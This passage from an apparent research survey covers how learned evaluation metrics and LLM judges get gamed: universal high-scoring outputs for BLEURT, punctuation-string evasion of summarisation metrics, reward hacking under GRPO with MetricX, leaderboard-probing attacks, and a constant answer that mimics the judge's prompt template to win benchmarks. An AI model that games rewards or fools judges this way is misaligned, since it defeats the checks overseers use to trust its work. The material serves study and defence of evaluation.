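The outer sum covers all pairs of a source sentence x and a reference y, and the inner sum covers the candidate translations ŷ. P is the probability that the system, with parameters θ, gives to a candidate. Δ is a loss that is low when the metric's score is high.

Suppose the system gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the metric scores them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. If the loss is one minus the score, the risk is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.36. Moving 0.1 of probability from the first candidate to the second lowers the risk to 0.34.

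Training follows the gradient of the risk with respect to θ:

∇R = Σ Σ Δ(ŷ, y) · ∇P(ŷ | x; θ).

Only P depends on θ, so the developer has to differentiate the translation system but not the metric. The metric supplies one number per candidate, which the developer can get through query access, without seeing the metric's parameters, as long as they can run it as often as training requires.

Yan and colleagues used this method in the experiment that made a system produce high-scoring text unrelated to its source. They first trained systems in the ordinary way to translate German, Chinese or Finnish to and from English. They then tuned a copy of each system on one metric at a time, with 12 candidates per sentence, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric, as a team that cared only about its leaderboard rank would.

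Besides the metrics already described, they tested BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability that the language model BART assigns to it, and UniTE, a metric trained on human ratings. The table shows how scores changed for English-to-German translation. A fall of more than 100 per cent means a positive score became negative.

| Metric used for tuning | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
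|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7% | −39.1% | −4.3% |

### One hotel review for every sentence

The system tuned on BLEURT translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff twice. It translated another 386 as a version that differs by one capital letter. The review scores 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. It is a universal output, and once training had produced it, anyone could submit it to a benchmark that used this version of BLEURT.

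Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy. If all 3,003 outputs differ, the entropy is log₂ 3,003 ≈ 11.55 bits, the same as for the human references. The system tuned on BLEURT had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences.

Tuning on BARTScore also produced universal outputs. For German-to-English translation, the most frequent ones consisted of the exclamation "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

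The study suggests two causes. The first is bias in the training data. The German–English corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, so the translation system could easily learn to produce them. BLEURT's training data also came partly from translation corpora, and the synthetic examples its developers added may have amplified the same bias. Retraining both models without the reviews would test this explanation.

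The second cause is the way a metric computes its score. BARTScore gives high scores to repetition because language models assign it high probability, just as the GPT-2-based metric gave high scores to strings of common phrases. When Yan and colleagues tuned a system on the probability of the reference given the candidate, they found universal suffixes, which a system can add to a correct translation without lowering the translation's BARTScore.

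Their repair adds information about individual words. One version mixes minimum risk training with the ordinary loss, which rewards the exact words of the reference:

L = λ · L_risk + (1 − λ) · L_ordinary.

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, scores on the metrics trained on human ratings rose while BLEU and BERTScore held steady. The other version tunes on two metrics at once. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET restored the entropy to 11.55 bits, and the combination with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 per cent. A text that exploits an error in one metric usually gains less on a second metric that doesn't share the error.

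The repair changes how a developer trains a translation system but does not change BLEURT's parameters, so the hotel review still scores 0.87 for anyone who submits it.

### Summaries made of punctuation

Yan and colleagues were studying how metrics guide training, whereas Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, deliberately tried to fool the metrics. They wanted to produce text that was clearly bad even without a human rater to confirm it, but that scored about as well as the output of good summarisation systems.

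A single full stop averaged a BERTScore of about 0.892 when compared with ordinary sentences, while the best of six well-known summarisers averaged 0.8885 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. BERTScore is calculated as F = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Since P cannot exceed 1, an F of 0.892 requires an R of at least 0.892/(2 − 0.892) ≈ 0.81, so the embedding of a full stop must have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more with the tokens of an ordinary sentence. When unrelated tokens are already this similar, little of the scale remains for differences in quality, and the six summarisers all scored between 0.864 and 0.889.

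Mu and Lim then built a text that would score well on several metrics at once. For BERTScore they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters a small population of strings and keeps the highest scorers. The strings contained only punctuation and other symbols. The search used BERTScore's outputs but not its gradients. After five rounds of less than two hours each on an ordinary processor, it had found a string that scored well against almost any sentence.

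They placed a jumble of phrases from the article after the symbols. A small network chose the phrases by predicting which of the article's words a summary will use. ROUGE and METEOR, which measure word overlap, ignore the symbols and score the jumble. BERTScore's network reads at most 512 tokens, so a long enough string of symbols fills its input and keeps the jumble out.

The better of two versions of Mu and Lim's attack scored 48.18 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, compared with 46.67 for the best real summariser. It came second on METEOR, and its BERTScore of 0.878 was higher than those of three of the six real systems. When Mu and Lim averaged the ranks on the three kinds of metric, their attack came second overall.

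Mu and Lim point out that a benchmark's organisers could stop this attack by rejecting long runs of symbols, but expect attackers to respond with fluent, false sentences. The hotel review already passes such a filter because it is almost entirely ordinary German words.

### Choosing among candidates

A developer can also tune a system's output without retraining it. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system generates many translations of one sentence, and the developer keeps the one that is most similar, on average, to all the others. If S is the set of translations and u(h, r) is a metric's score for candidate h with r as the reference, the choice is the h with the highest value of

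(1/|S|) Σ u(h, r), summed over all r in S.

The other candidates stand in for a human reference. Suppose a system produces three translations of the French sentence about foreign cars, *people like foreign cars*, *people love foreign cars* and *people like visiting places abroad*. Let the similarity u between two sentences be twice the number of words they share divided by their total number of words. The first two candidates share three words, so their similarity is 6/8 = 0.75. The first and third share two words (4/9 ≈ 0.44), and the second and third share one (2/9 ≈ 0.22).

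| Candidate | Average similarity to the other two |
|---|---|
| people like foreign cars | 0.60 |
| people love foreign cars | 0.49 |
| people like visiting places abroad | 0.33 |

The first candidate has the highest total and the mistranslation has the lowest. Comparing each candidate with itself too would add the same amount to all three totals. The method works here because the system is right more often than it is wrong, and its errors differ from one another.

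Optimising for a learned metric works less well for errors that the metric barely penalises. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) generated 100 translations of each sentence and used COMET to choose one. For a German sentence about a musician who left his band in 1970, the chosen translation gave the year as 1980. In several such cases, most of the other candidates had the right number. If a wrong year lowers a candidate's score by 0.01 and smoother wording raises it by 0.02, that candidate will outscore an otherwise identical one with the right year and rougher wording.

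Amrhein and Sennrich checked the numbers in their German and English translations by hand. When they selected translations with BLEU or the overlap metric chrF++, about 4.5 per cent of the numbers were wrong. The figure was 7.2 per cent with a 2020 version of COMET and 16.6 per cent with a 2021 version trained on error annotations. To reduce these errors, they retrained the 2020 version on synthetic examples of wrong numbers and names. The selected translations improved but still had more mismatched numbers than those from beam search, the usual method of looking for a highly probable translation.

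### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when developers use the same metric, or related ones, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. They distinguish direct interference, where developers use the metric to choose among finished outputs, from indirect interference, where the metric influences the system's parameters through the training data or objective.

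The experiment on direct interference used a translation model called Tower-v2-7B, which generated 20 candidates for each sentence. The baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. The table shows results for English-to-Chinese translation, where the effect was clearest. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Selection | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
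|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| By COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| By BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| By chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the translations it had helped select. Selecting with a neural metric lowered the overlap metrics' scores but raised MetricX's. In the other three language directions tested, selecting with COMET also raised BLEURT's scores, and vice versa. LLM judges showed the same pattern. Selecting with Prometheus 2, an open model trained to evaluate text, raised its own average rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

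Developers often try to avoid interference by evaluating with a different metric. This fails if the second metric has the same errors, which is likely when both have similar architectures and training data. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found such shared errors across 14 language pairs. When they used MetricX to select from 128 translations by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the average xCOMET-XXL score rose from 82.3 to 85.5, while chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3. A developer who reported only neural metrics would have seen several of them appear to confirm an improvement.

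Pombal and colleagues also compared scores passage by passage. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, without any selection, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for over 70 per cent of passages. With selection by COMET, the two metrics agreed for about 63 per cent, and for roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. In an ordinary comparison of two systems, a gain of that size would suggest a difference that human raters could see.

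Indirect interference, where a metric is used to select training data, did less damage. One experiment compared small models trained on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for having the highest CometKiwi scores. The CometKiwi selection improved every metric, including chrF and BLEU, so some of the gain was probably real. But models trained on a metric's selection still tended to do best on that metric and related ones, which makes it hard to tell which metric was the best filter.

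### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no new human ratings. Its steps for a system tuned on COMET are:

1. Collect translations from systems that were not tuned on COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores. The study used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
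3. Score the tuned system's translations with the other metrics, and use the model's prediction in place of the actual COMET score.

Suppose untuned translations with a chrF of 40 and a MetricX penalty of 1.3 usually score about 87 on COMET. If a tuned translation has the same chrF and MetricX scores but a COMET score of 89, its corrected COMET score is 87.

Pombal and colleagues tested the correction on 11 language pairs using human ratings from WMT24. One entrant had used COMET to select its translations, and it ranked first in every pair on the automatic metrics but not in the human ratings. They compared this system with its rivals using soft pairwise accuracy, which takes statistical confidence into account. The corrected score and plain COMET were practically tied, at 0.8278 and 0.8277. When the comparison included only the strongest rivals, the corrected score did slightly better,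 at 0.6846 to 0.6775.

A version that used only reference-based metrics as inputs and learned from all the untuned systems reached 0.8656. This is more promising, but it was the best of many variants tested on the same data, so its advantage may partly be luck. Selection by COMET also inflates scores on the other neural metrics, so the inputs to the correction are too high. Replacing COMET with xCOMET, MetricX or CometKiwi didn't help either, as all three scored between 0.8199 and 0.8219.

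### MetricX as a training reward

Minimum risk training is one form of reinforcement learning, and newer forms also need only the metric's scores. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (*Mending the Holes*, 2026) wanted to improve translation into languages with few human translations to learn from, so they used MetricX-24 without reference translations.

For each sentence, the language model produces eight translations. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each translation's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the translations with positive results more likely and the others less likely. An error in MetricX affects training whenever a bad translation scores above its group's average.

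Liu and colleagues show what this can lead to with an English sentence about gymnastics that a model was meant to translate into Chinese. MetricX scores here run from −25 to a perfect 0. A Korean translation scored −2.36, an English paraphrase −3.08, and a Chinese version with extra content −2.05. In their early experiments, a small model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX takes a source, a translation and an optional reference joined into one input, so the second copy could serve as a reference that matched the translation perfectly. The small model did this every time, though larger models did not.

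To repair the reward, they added two checks. The first uses language-identification software and gives the minimum reward of −25 to any output in the wrong language. The second, word alignment, uses embeddings to pair words in the source with words in the output. If there are k pairs, m source words and n output words, the precision is k/n and the recall is k/m. They combined precision and recall into an alignment score, A, using the same formula as BERTScore.

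Invented content lowers the precision and omissions lower the recall. When the translation is in the right language, the full reward is the MetricX score plus 20A. Word alignment also has a weakness, because words copied from the source align perfectly with themselves. Liu and colleagues therefore use another program to find and mask passages in the wrong language before they compute A.

The table shows the effect on LLaMAX3-8B, an open multilingual model. spBLEU is a form of BLEU that works across many writing systems. The last two columns show average scores for translations from the main test languages. In the last column, outputs in the wrong language receive the lowest possible score.

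| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens (reference: 62) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

xCOMET was slightly higher with the language check alone than with both checks, even though the translations were too long and spBLEU was much lower. Someone who relied on xCOMET would have seen no need for the word-alignment check. The metrics also conflicted when Liu and colleagues varied the weight on A. Raising it from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 but made both neural metrics slightly worse. At 25, all three were worse than at 20.

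Human raters also compared the original model with the fully repaired one. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the repaired model's translations in 42 per cent of cases and the original's in 24 per cent, and judged the two equally good in 34 per cent. For English to Kannada, they preferred the repaired model's in 51 per cent and the original's in 10 per cent, and judged them equally good in 39 per cent.

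### A scorer that does not change with the system

A frozen metric can also start out accurate and become unreliable within a single training run. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports this with video subtitles. The researchers trained a reward model to distinguish translations by GPT-4o from weaker ones by a 7-billion-parameter model, and it reached 99.5 per cent accuracy. They then froze the reward model and used it to train the weaker model.

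The reward rose throughout training. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between the trained model and the strong translations narrowed and then widened. The model had learned to add content that was not in the original subtitles. GPT-4o was not a neutral judge, because it had also produced the strong translations, but the invented content is an error whichever judge is used.

To fix this, they retrain the reward model in every round on the translation model's latest output, so that it learns to recognise new kinds of bad translation. They also train it to predict BLEU scores, which made the process more stable. The owner of a fixed benchmark cannot retrain its metric this way without making new results incomparable with earlier ones.

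### When human raters agree

Optimising a learned metric often improves translations. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) used BLEURT to choose one of 1,000 English-to-German translations of each sentence. Professional translators gave penalty points for errors, as in MetricX's training data. The average penalty fell from 2.03 points per passage with beam search to 1.66 with the BLEURT selection, although BLEU also fell, from 34.3 to 25.4. The selected translations used less common words and phrasings, which matched the reference less often but were more appropriate.

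The selected translations did improve on beam search, but BLEURT exaggerated the improvement. It scored them at 79.0 and a second human translation at 75.6, although they were not better than the human translation, in which the professionals found only 0.39 error points per passage.

The same method can also make translations worse. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller translation model, BLEURT scores rose slightly but human ratings fell sharply. They also tried choosing the candidate with the highest score on COMET-QE, which compares a translation directly with its source, but some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. Unlike this approach, minimum Bayes risk decoding offers some protection against unrelated translations, since they will differ from most of the other candidates.

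| Study | How the developers chose translations | Metric's score | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues, larger model | Similarity to other candidates, by BLEURT | 71.6 → 79.0 | Better: error points fell from 2.03 to 1.66 |
| Freitag and colleagues, smaller model | Similarity to other candidates, by BLEURT | 69.7 → 70.5 | Worse: rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55 out of 6 |
| Freitag and colleagues, larger model | Highest score on the 2021 COMET-QE | 10.9 → 12.8 | Worse: rating fell from 4.47 to 3.44 out of 6 |
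| Kovacs and colleagues | Similarity to other candidates, by MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 → 0.66 | No better than greedy decoding |

In the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues, selecting candidates with any single metric gave no better translations than greedy decoding. They suggest that the selection favoured fluent but inaccurate candidates. They also started with a much more capable model than Freitag and colleagues did. If that model made fewer translation errors, more of the remaining differences in score may have come from the metric's own mistakes.

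Averaging ranks across metrics did help. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters significantly preferred these outputs to those from greedy decoding, which fits the finding that tuning on two metrics prevented the collapse on BLEURT.

In the study by Yan and colleagues, however, tuning on COMET or UniTE did not produce universal outputs. Access to the source sentence cannot fully explain this, because the version of UniTE that uses only the reference did not collapse either. Tuning on BLEURT led to collapse in only some translation directions. When Yan and colleagues tuned on BLEURT for translation into English, scores on the other metrics held steady or improved.

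This is evidence that some metrics are harder to exploit than others, but it doesn't show that COMET and UniTE are safe. Both start from the same pretrained network, XLM-RoBERTa, so a rise in one only weakly confirms a rise in the other. Yan and colleagues had no human ratings of the tuned translations. Their English-to-German training reached its highest COMET score after 550 updates, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT. The candidates all came from beam search, which stays close to outputs to which the system assigns high probability. A different search might find errors that this one missed, as Amrhein and Sennrich did for an earlier COMET by sampling more widely.

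### Telling a real gain from a gamed one

The most direct test is to have people compare the tuned and untuned outputs for the same sources without knowing which is which. Kovacs and colleagues had the same rater judge every translation of a given source, so that differences in strictness between raters would not look like differences between systems. Including a human translation also helps, because it can reveal that a metric scores a system's output above a translation that raters consider far better.

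Developers also need checks that are cheaper than human ratings. Counting distinct outputs would have exposed the hotel review, and checking language and length would have exposed the MetricX failures. For minimum Bayes risk decoding, developers can compare the numbers and names in the output with those in the source. These checks catch only the errors developers think to look for.

Comparing metrics of different kinds is a more general check, but a fall in BLEU or chrF does not prove that a system is gaming the learned metric. Raters preferred the BLEURT-selected translations even though they scored nearly nine BLEU points lower. A fall to zero is much stronger evidence of gaming. A real gain is more likely when a neural metric and an overlap metric both improve, as they did with the fully repaired MetricX reward, than when only related neural metrics improve.

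*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) combines several of these precautions. It uses CometKiwi only to choose among candidate translations and evaluates the results with five other metrics, two of them based on overlap. It also adds human ratings for English-to-Japanese translation. These ratings matter even when all five metrics agree because, as Yan and colleagues point out, comparing metrics cannot reveal a defect they all share.

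## Attacks that do not use the model's parameters

Yan and colleagues' garbled hotel review, which BLEURT scored highly, came from a training method that used only the metric's scores, not its gradients. This case refutes the plain claim that gaming a metric requires its parameters. But BLEURT is free to download, so they could score as many texts as they liked. The owner of a private metric can give outsiders much less, perhaps a few scores a week or only a place in a ranking, though that may still be enough for an attack.

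### Kinds of access

*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) orders the kinds of information an attacker may have by which can be computed from which others. An attacker with a network's parameters can run it to get its scores, then take the highest score to get its decision. Parameters therefore reveal everything that scores do, and scores reveal everything that decisions do. Training data falls outside this order because an attacker can have all of the data and no access to the model, or the reverse. The table applies the idea to text benchmarks.

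| What the attacker has | What it makes possible | Example for a text benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Exact gradients and unlimited private trials | A metric anyone can download, such as COMET |
| Scores | Estimated gradients and random search | A private metric that returns a number for each text |
| Decisions only | A search along the border between two answers | A judge that only names the better of two texts |
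| A surrogate model | Gradient attacks on the surrogate, which may also work on the target | An open metric related to the private one |
| Training data | A home-made surrogate | Published human ratings from WMT |
| Nothing | Reuse of a text that worked elsewhere | A universal output that somebody else found |

### Attacking a copy

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes gradients on a surrogate model and hopes that the resulting adversarial example also fools the target. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to pick up the same fragile features. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, separate two versions. In the simpler one, the attacker trains the surrogate on the target's own training data with the original labels, and never consults the target at all. The adaptive version, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed, also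 uses queries:

1. Collect some images of the right kind, or generate artificial ones if there are too few.
2. Submit them to the target and record its answers, including the wrong ones.
3. Train a surrogate on the images with those answers as labels, so that it imitates the target's mistakes as well as its successes.
4. Run projected gradient descent or another gradient attack on the surrogate.
5. Submit the perturbed images to the target.

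Yanpei Liu and colleagues made perturbations more likely to fool the target model by attacking several surrogate models at once, reasoning that a perturbation that fools several different networks will probably fool another.

Mahmood and colleagues tested nine published defences for image classifiers against the adaptive attack and others. Seven of the defences improved security by less than 25 per cent over an undefended network, even though the attacker never saw the model's parameters.

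Surrogates for text metrics are easy to find. Many metrics start from the same few pretrained networks and are trained on the same WMT ratings, so an entrant can optimise a public metric and expect some of the gain to carry over to a private one. Kovacs and colleagues saw this happen unintentionally when they selected translations with MetricX and the xCOMET-XXL scores also rose.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

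An attacker who can see scores doesn't need a surrogate, because scores are enough to estimate each partial derivative. Let s(x) be the score the attacker wants to raise, and let eᵢ be an image that is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. Then for a small step h,

∂s/∂xᵢ ≈ [s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

Suppose that "cat" leads "dog" by 0.3, so the dog score minus the cat score is −0.3. The attacker raises one pixel value by 0.01 and gets −0.2998, then lowers it by 0.01 and gets −0.3002. The estimated derivative is 0.0004/0.02 = 0.02. (A classifier that reports only probabilities gives away the same information, since the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between the two scores.)

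Estimating a gradient one number at a time takes two queries for each number in the image, or 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient, but twenty rounds of projected gradient descent would take 122,880 queries per image. Random search usually takes fewer. Square Attack, a random search method that never estimates a gradient, is limited to 5,000 queries in AutoAttack.

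The estimate doesn't carry over directly to text, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. Attackers of text metrics instead try whole words or whole outputs and keep whatever scores best.

### When the model returns only a label

If a classifier answers "cat" or "dog" and nothing else, most small changes to a photograph produce no visible effect, and there seems to be nothing to follow. Decision-based attacks get around this by working at the border between two classes, where a tiny change does alter the answer. HopSkipJump, one of the attacks that Mahmood and colleagues cite, proceeds roughly like this:

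1. Begin with any image that the classifier calls "dog", even an obvious photograph of a dog.
2. Blend it half and half with the cat photograph and ask for a label. Keep halving the interval until two almost identical blends get different labels. Ten queries narrow the position of the border to about a thousandth of the original distance.
3. Make many small random changes to the blend at the border. Average the changes, counting those labelled "dog" as positive and those labelled "cat" as negative. The average points approximately along the gradient.
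4. Take a step in that direction, then blend towards the cat photograph again.

After each round the image looks more like the cat while the model still labels it "dog", and the attacker stops once the image is within the perturbation budget. Mahmood and colleagues note that such attacks can do badly against models with a random component, and that adding even a little noise to the input may defeat them.

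Hiding the gradient gives little protection. A defence can make the gradient useless and so survive a gradient attack, yet fail against an attacker who never computes one. Mahmood and colleagues warn that an image classifier, unlike a cryptographic system, can withstand an attacker who knows everything about it and still fail against one who knows less. AutoAttack exposed a network of this kind, on which Square Attack did far better than the standard gradient attack. Having the parameters does not hinder an attacker, who can run Square Attack too, but it makes it possible to test the network with a gradient attack and get a misleading result.

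### How much each kind of knowledge is worth

Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 recent papers on attacks against image classifiers, chose 20 for quality and relevance, and sorted the attacks by what the attacker knew. The table gives the share of images that the classifiers got wrong under attack. "Defended" here mostly means adversarially trained.

| Attacker's knowledge | Undefended, ImageNet | Undefended, CIFAR-10 | Defended, CIFAR-10 |
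|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | over 95% | 99.96% | 21–42% |
| Scores | 98.5% | 100% | – |
| Decisions only | 99.5% | – | – |
| Surrogate trained on the target's data | 72–93% | 92.6% | 42.5% |
| Surrogate trained on other data | – | 47.2% | – |

Keeping the parameters secret therefore gave undefended networks almost no protection. An attacker who saw only labels could still make a classifier nearly useless. Transfer attacks were almost as effective when the attacker knew the training data and procedure. Without the training data, one attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped to 47.2 per cent, though its target was an unusual network that no other study used. Fenaux and Kerschbaum complain that papers on transfer attacks often assume knowledge of the training procedure without saying so.

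The table can't support a finer ranking than that, because each figure comes from the attack's own inventors, and the perturbation budgets and norms differ between attacks. The errors also include images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway, about a quarter of them on ImageNet. One more transfer attack on ImageNet reached only 19.1 per cent, on a single network, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum set it aside.

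The last column needs the most care because the transfer attacks and the attacks with full knowledge were tested on different defended networks. The transfer attacks seem to do as well as the others, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that the transfer setting may be easier than researchers had thought. (They print 47.52 per cent for the transfer attack, but the five results they list average 42.52.) Four of the five defended networks in the transfer study had a weaker kind of adversarial training. The fifth used the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the transfer attack raised its error rate only from 12.9 to 21.6 per cent. Projected gradient descent with the parameters had raised the error rate of a similarly trained network to 54.2 per cent. So access to the parameters probably matters very little until a model is well defended, when it matters a good deal.

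### What a leaderboard gives away

The attacks described so far exploit weaknesses in a model. An entrant can also use published scores to work out the answers to the test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this for competitions like those on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions for examples whose true labels the host keeps secret. The host scores each submission and publishes the result, and contestants may submit repeatedly.

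Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who hasn't read any of them submits 100 lists of random answers. The scores average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The lists that score above 50 per cent have an average of about 51.3 per cent, so each of their answers is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

The contestant now keeps these 50 or so lists and answers each question by majority vote among them. Many small advantages add up, just as many small pixel changes did, and the combined list scores about 57 per cent. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, describes a more efficient version that also uses the bad lists. A list that scores 48 per cent becomes one that scores 52 if every answer is reversed. With all 100 lists voting, the result is about 60 per cent. In general, k random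 submissions to a test with n questions give an expected score of roughly

Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For 1,000 submissions the formula gives 79 per cent, and Zheng's simulation reached about 80.

The combined list reflects no skill and would score 50 per cent on new questions. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public ranking. The attack steadily raised the public score, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

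This attack also works on a private text metric that reports only an average over the test set. An entrant with two translations of every passage can submit random mixtures of the two, keep the mixtures that score above average, and choose for each passage the translation that appears in most of them. As submissions accumulate, these choices reveal which translation of each passage the metric scores higher.

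### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish less. Their Ladder mechanism has a step size η, and for each new submission the host does the following:

1. Compute the submission's score privately.
2. If it beats the entrant's best published score by more than η, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise publish the old best score again.

With η = 0.01 and a published best of 0.50, a random list that scores 0.506 leaves the published score unchanged, as does one that scores 0.48. The contestant can't tell them apart, so the majority vote gains no information from them. The published score can also rise only about 1/η times, or 100 here, which limits how much all the submissions together can reveal.

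Blum and Hardt use this limit to prove that, with a suitable η, the published score is very likely to stay close to the entrant's true best score. For k submissions and n test items, the error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow like √(k/n). The difference is large because a logarithm changes little when the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000. They also prove that no mechanism can get the error below the order of √(log(k)/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrows the gap between these upper and lower bounds with a randomised version whose error shrinks like 1/n^0.4.

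By Zheng's calculation, the Ladder's guarantee requires about a thousand test items for a leaderboard precise to 0.1 and about a million for one precise to 0.01. An entrant with many accounts can defeat the mechanism, and if each submission comes from a new account, the Ladder is no better than an ordinary leaderboard. Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks is also unsafe. Zheng describes a contestant with two accounts who changes one answer at a time, checks whether one account overtakes the other, and continues until every answer is right.

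Ordinary contestants may do little harm. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recompute the ranking of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams, the order was almost the same as under Kaggle's own system. Kaggle also picks its winners using separate labels that never contribute to the public ranking. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) likewise recommends judging contestants only on examples about which the host has reported nothing.

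Neither hidden test items nor the Ladder is enough to protect a benchmark that uses a learned metric. Hidden items stop an entrant from learning the test, and the Ladder keeps the published score close to the score the entrant would get on fresh items with the same scoring function. But a universal output exploits the scoring function, which is the same for every item. If BLEURT does the scoring, the hotel review gets a high score on fresh items too.

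### A constant answer that beat real chatbots

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested this case on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, such as requests for advice or explanations. The judge, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, compares each answer with a reference answer and picks the better one. The main score is the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

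The attackers entered a "null model", a program that ignores the instruction and always returns the same text. They could query the judge through its public interface but had no access to its parameters. They treated the 805 test instructions as secret, but they knew the prompt template, the standard text into which the benchmark pastes the two answers before sending them to the judge.

The attackers first tried persuasive text claiming that the answer was accurate, complete and deserving of a high mark. Such answers won less than 1 per cent of the time. Next they wrote an answer by hand that imitated the layout of the prompt template, so that the judge misidentified where the submission ended and evaluated a comparison that the attackers had made up. This answer had to work whether the benchmark placed it first or second, and it won 76.8 per cent of the time.

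Finally, they put a string of tokens in front of this answer and improved the string by random search. In each round they changed some tokens, had the judge evaluate the result, and kept the change if it raised the average probability of a win across several instructions. The instructions came from a public dataset unrelated to the benchmark. For AlpacaEval they used ten instructions and 384 rounds, or 3,840 judgements if each round tested one variant once per instruction.

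| Benchmark | Best genuine entry, verified | Hand-written constant answer | With random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The correction for length helped the cheat, since the constant answer was short. Without it, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 76.9 per cent.

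A person who glanced at the submission would have rejected it. Gilmer and colleagues' scheme classifies it as an unconstrained input, and it succeeds only where no person reads the submissions. But it shows that keeping both the weights and the questions secret doesn't protect a benchmark. The attackers benefited most from knowing the prompt template, which isn't a parameter. Most of the gain came from the hand-written stage, before the random search began.

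### Answers with almost nothing in them

Judges also fail when they only have to compare an answer with a known solution, which should be easier than judging open-ended advice. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this by accident while training a language model by reinforcement learning. Their judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, was given the question, the reference solution and the model's response, and replied yes or no. Training collapsed as the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The responses were usually stock phrases for introducing a solution, with no solution after them, but the judge kept marking them correct.

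They then tested ten such responses on a range of judges. Some were a single punctuation mark or a blank space, and others were short opening phrases in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical. None of the responses answers a question, so a perfect judge would reject them all.

| Judge | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case |
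|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
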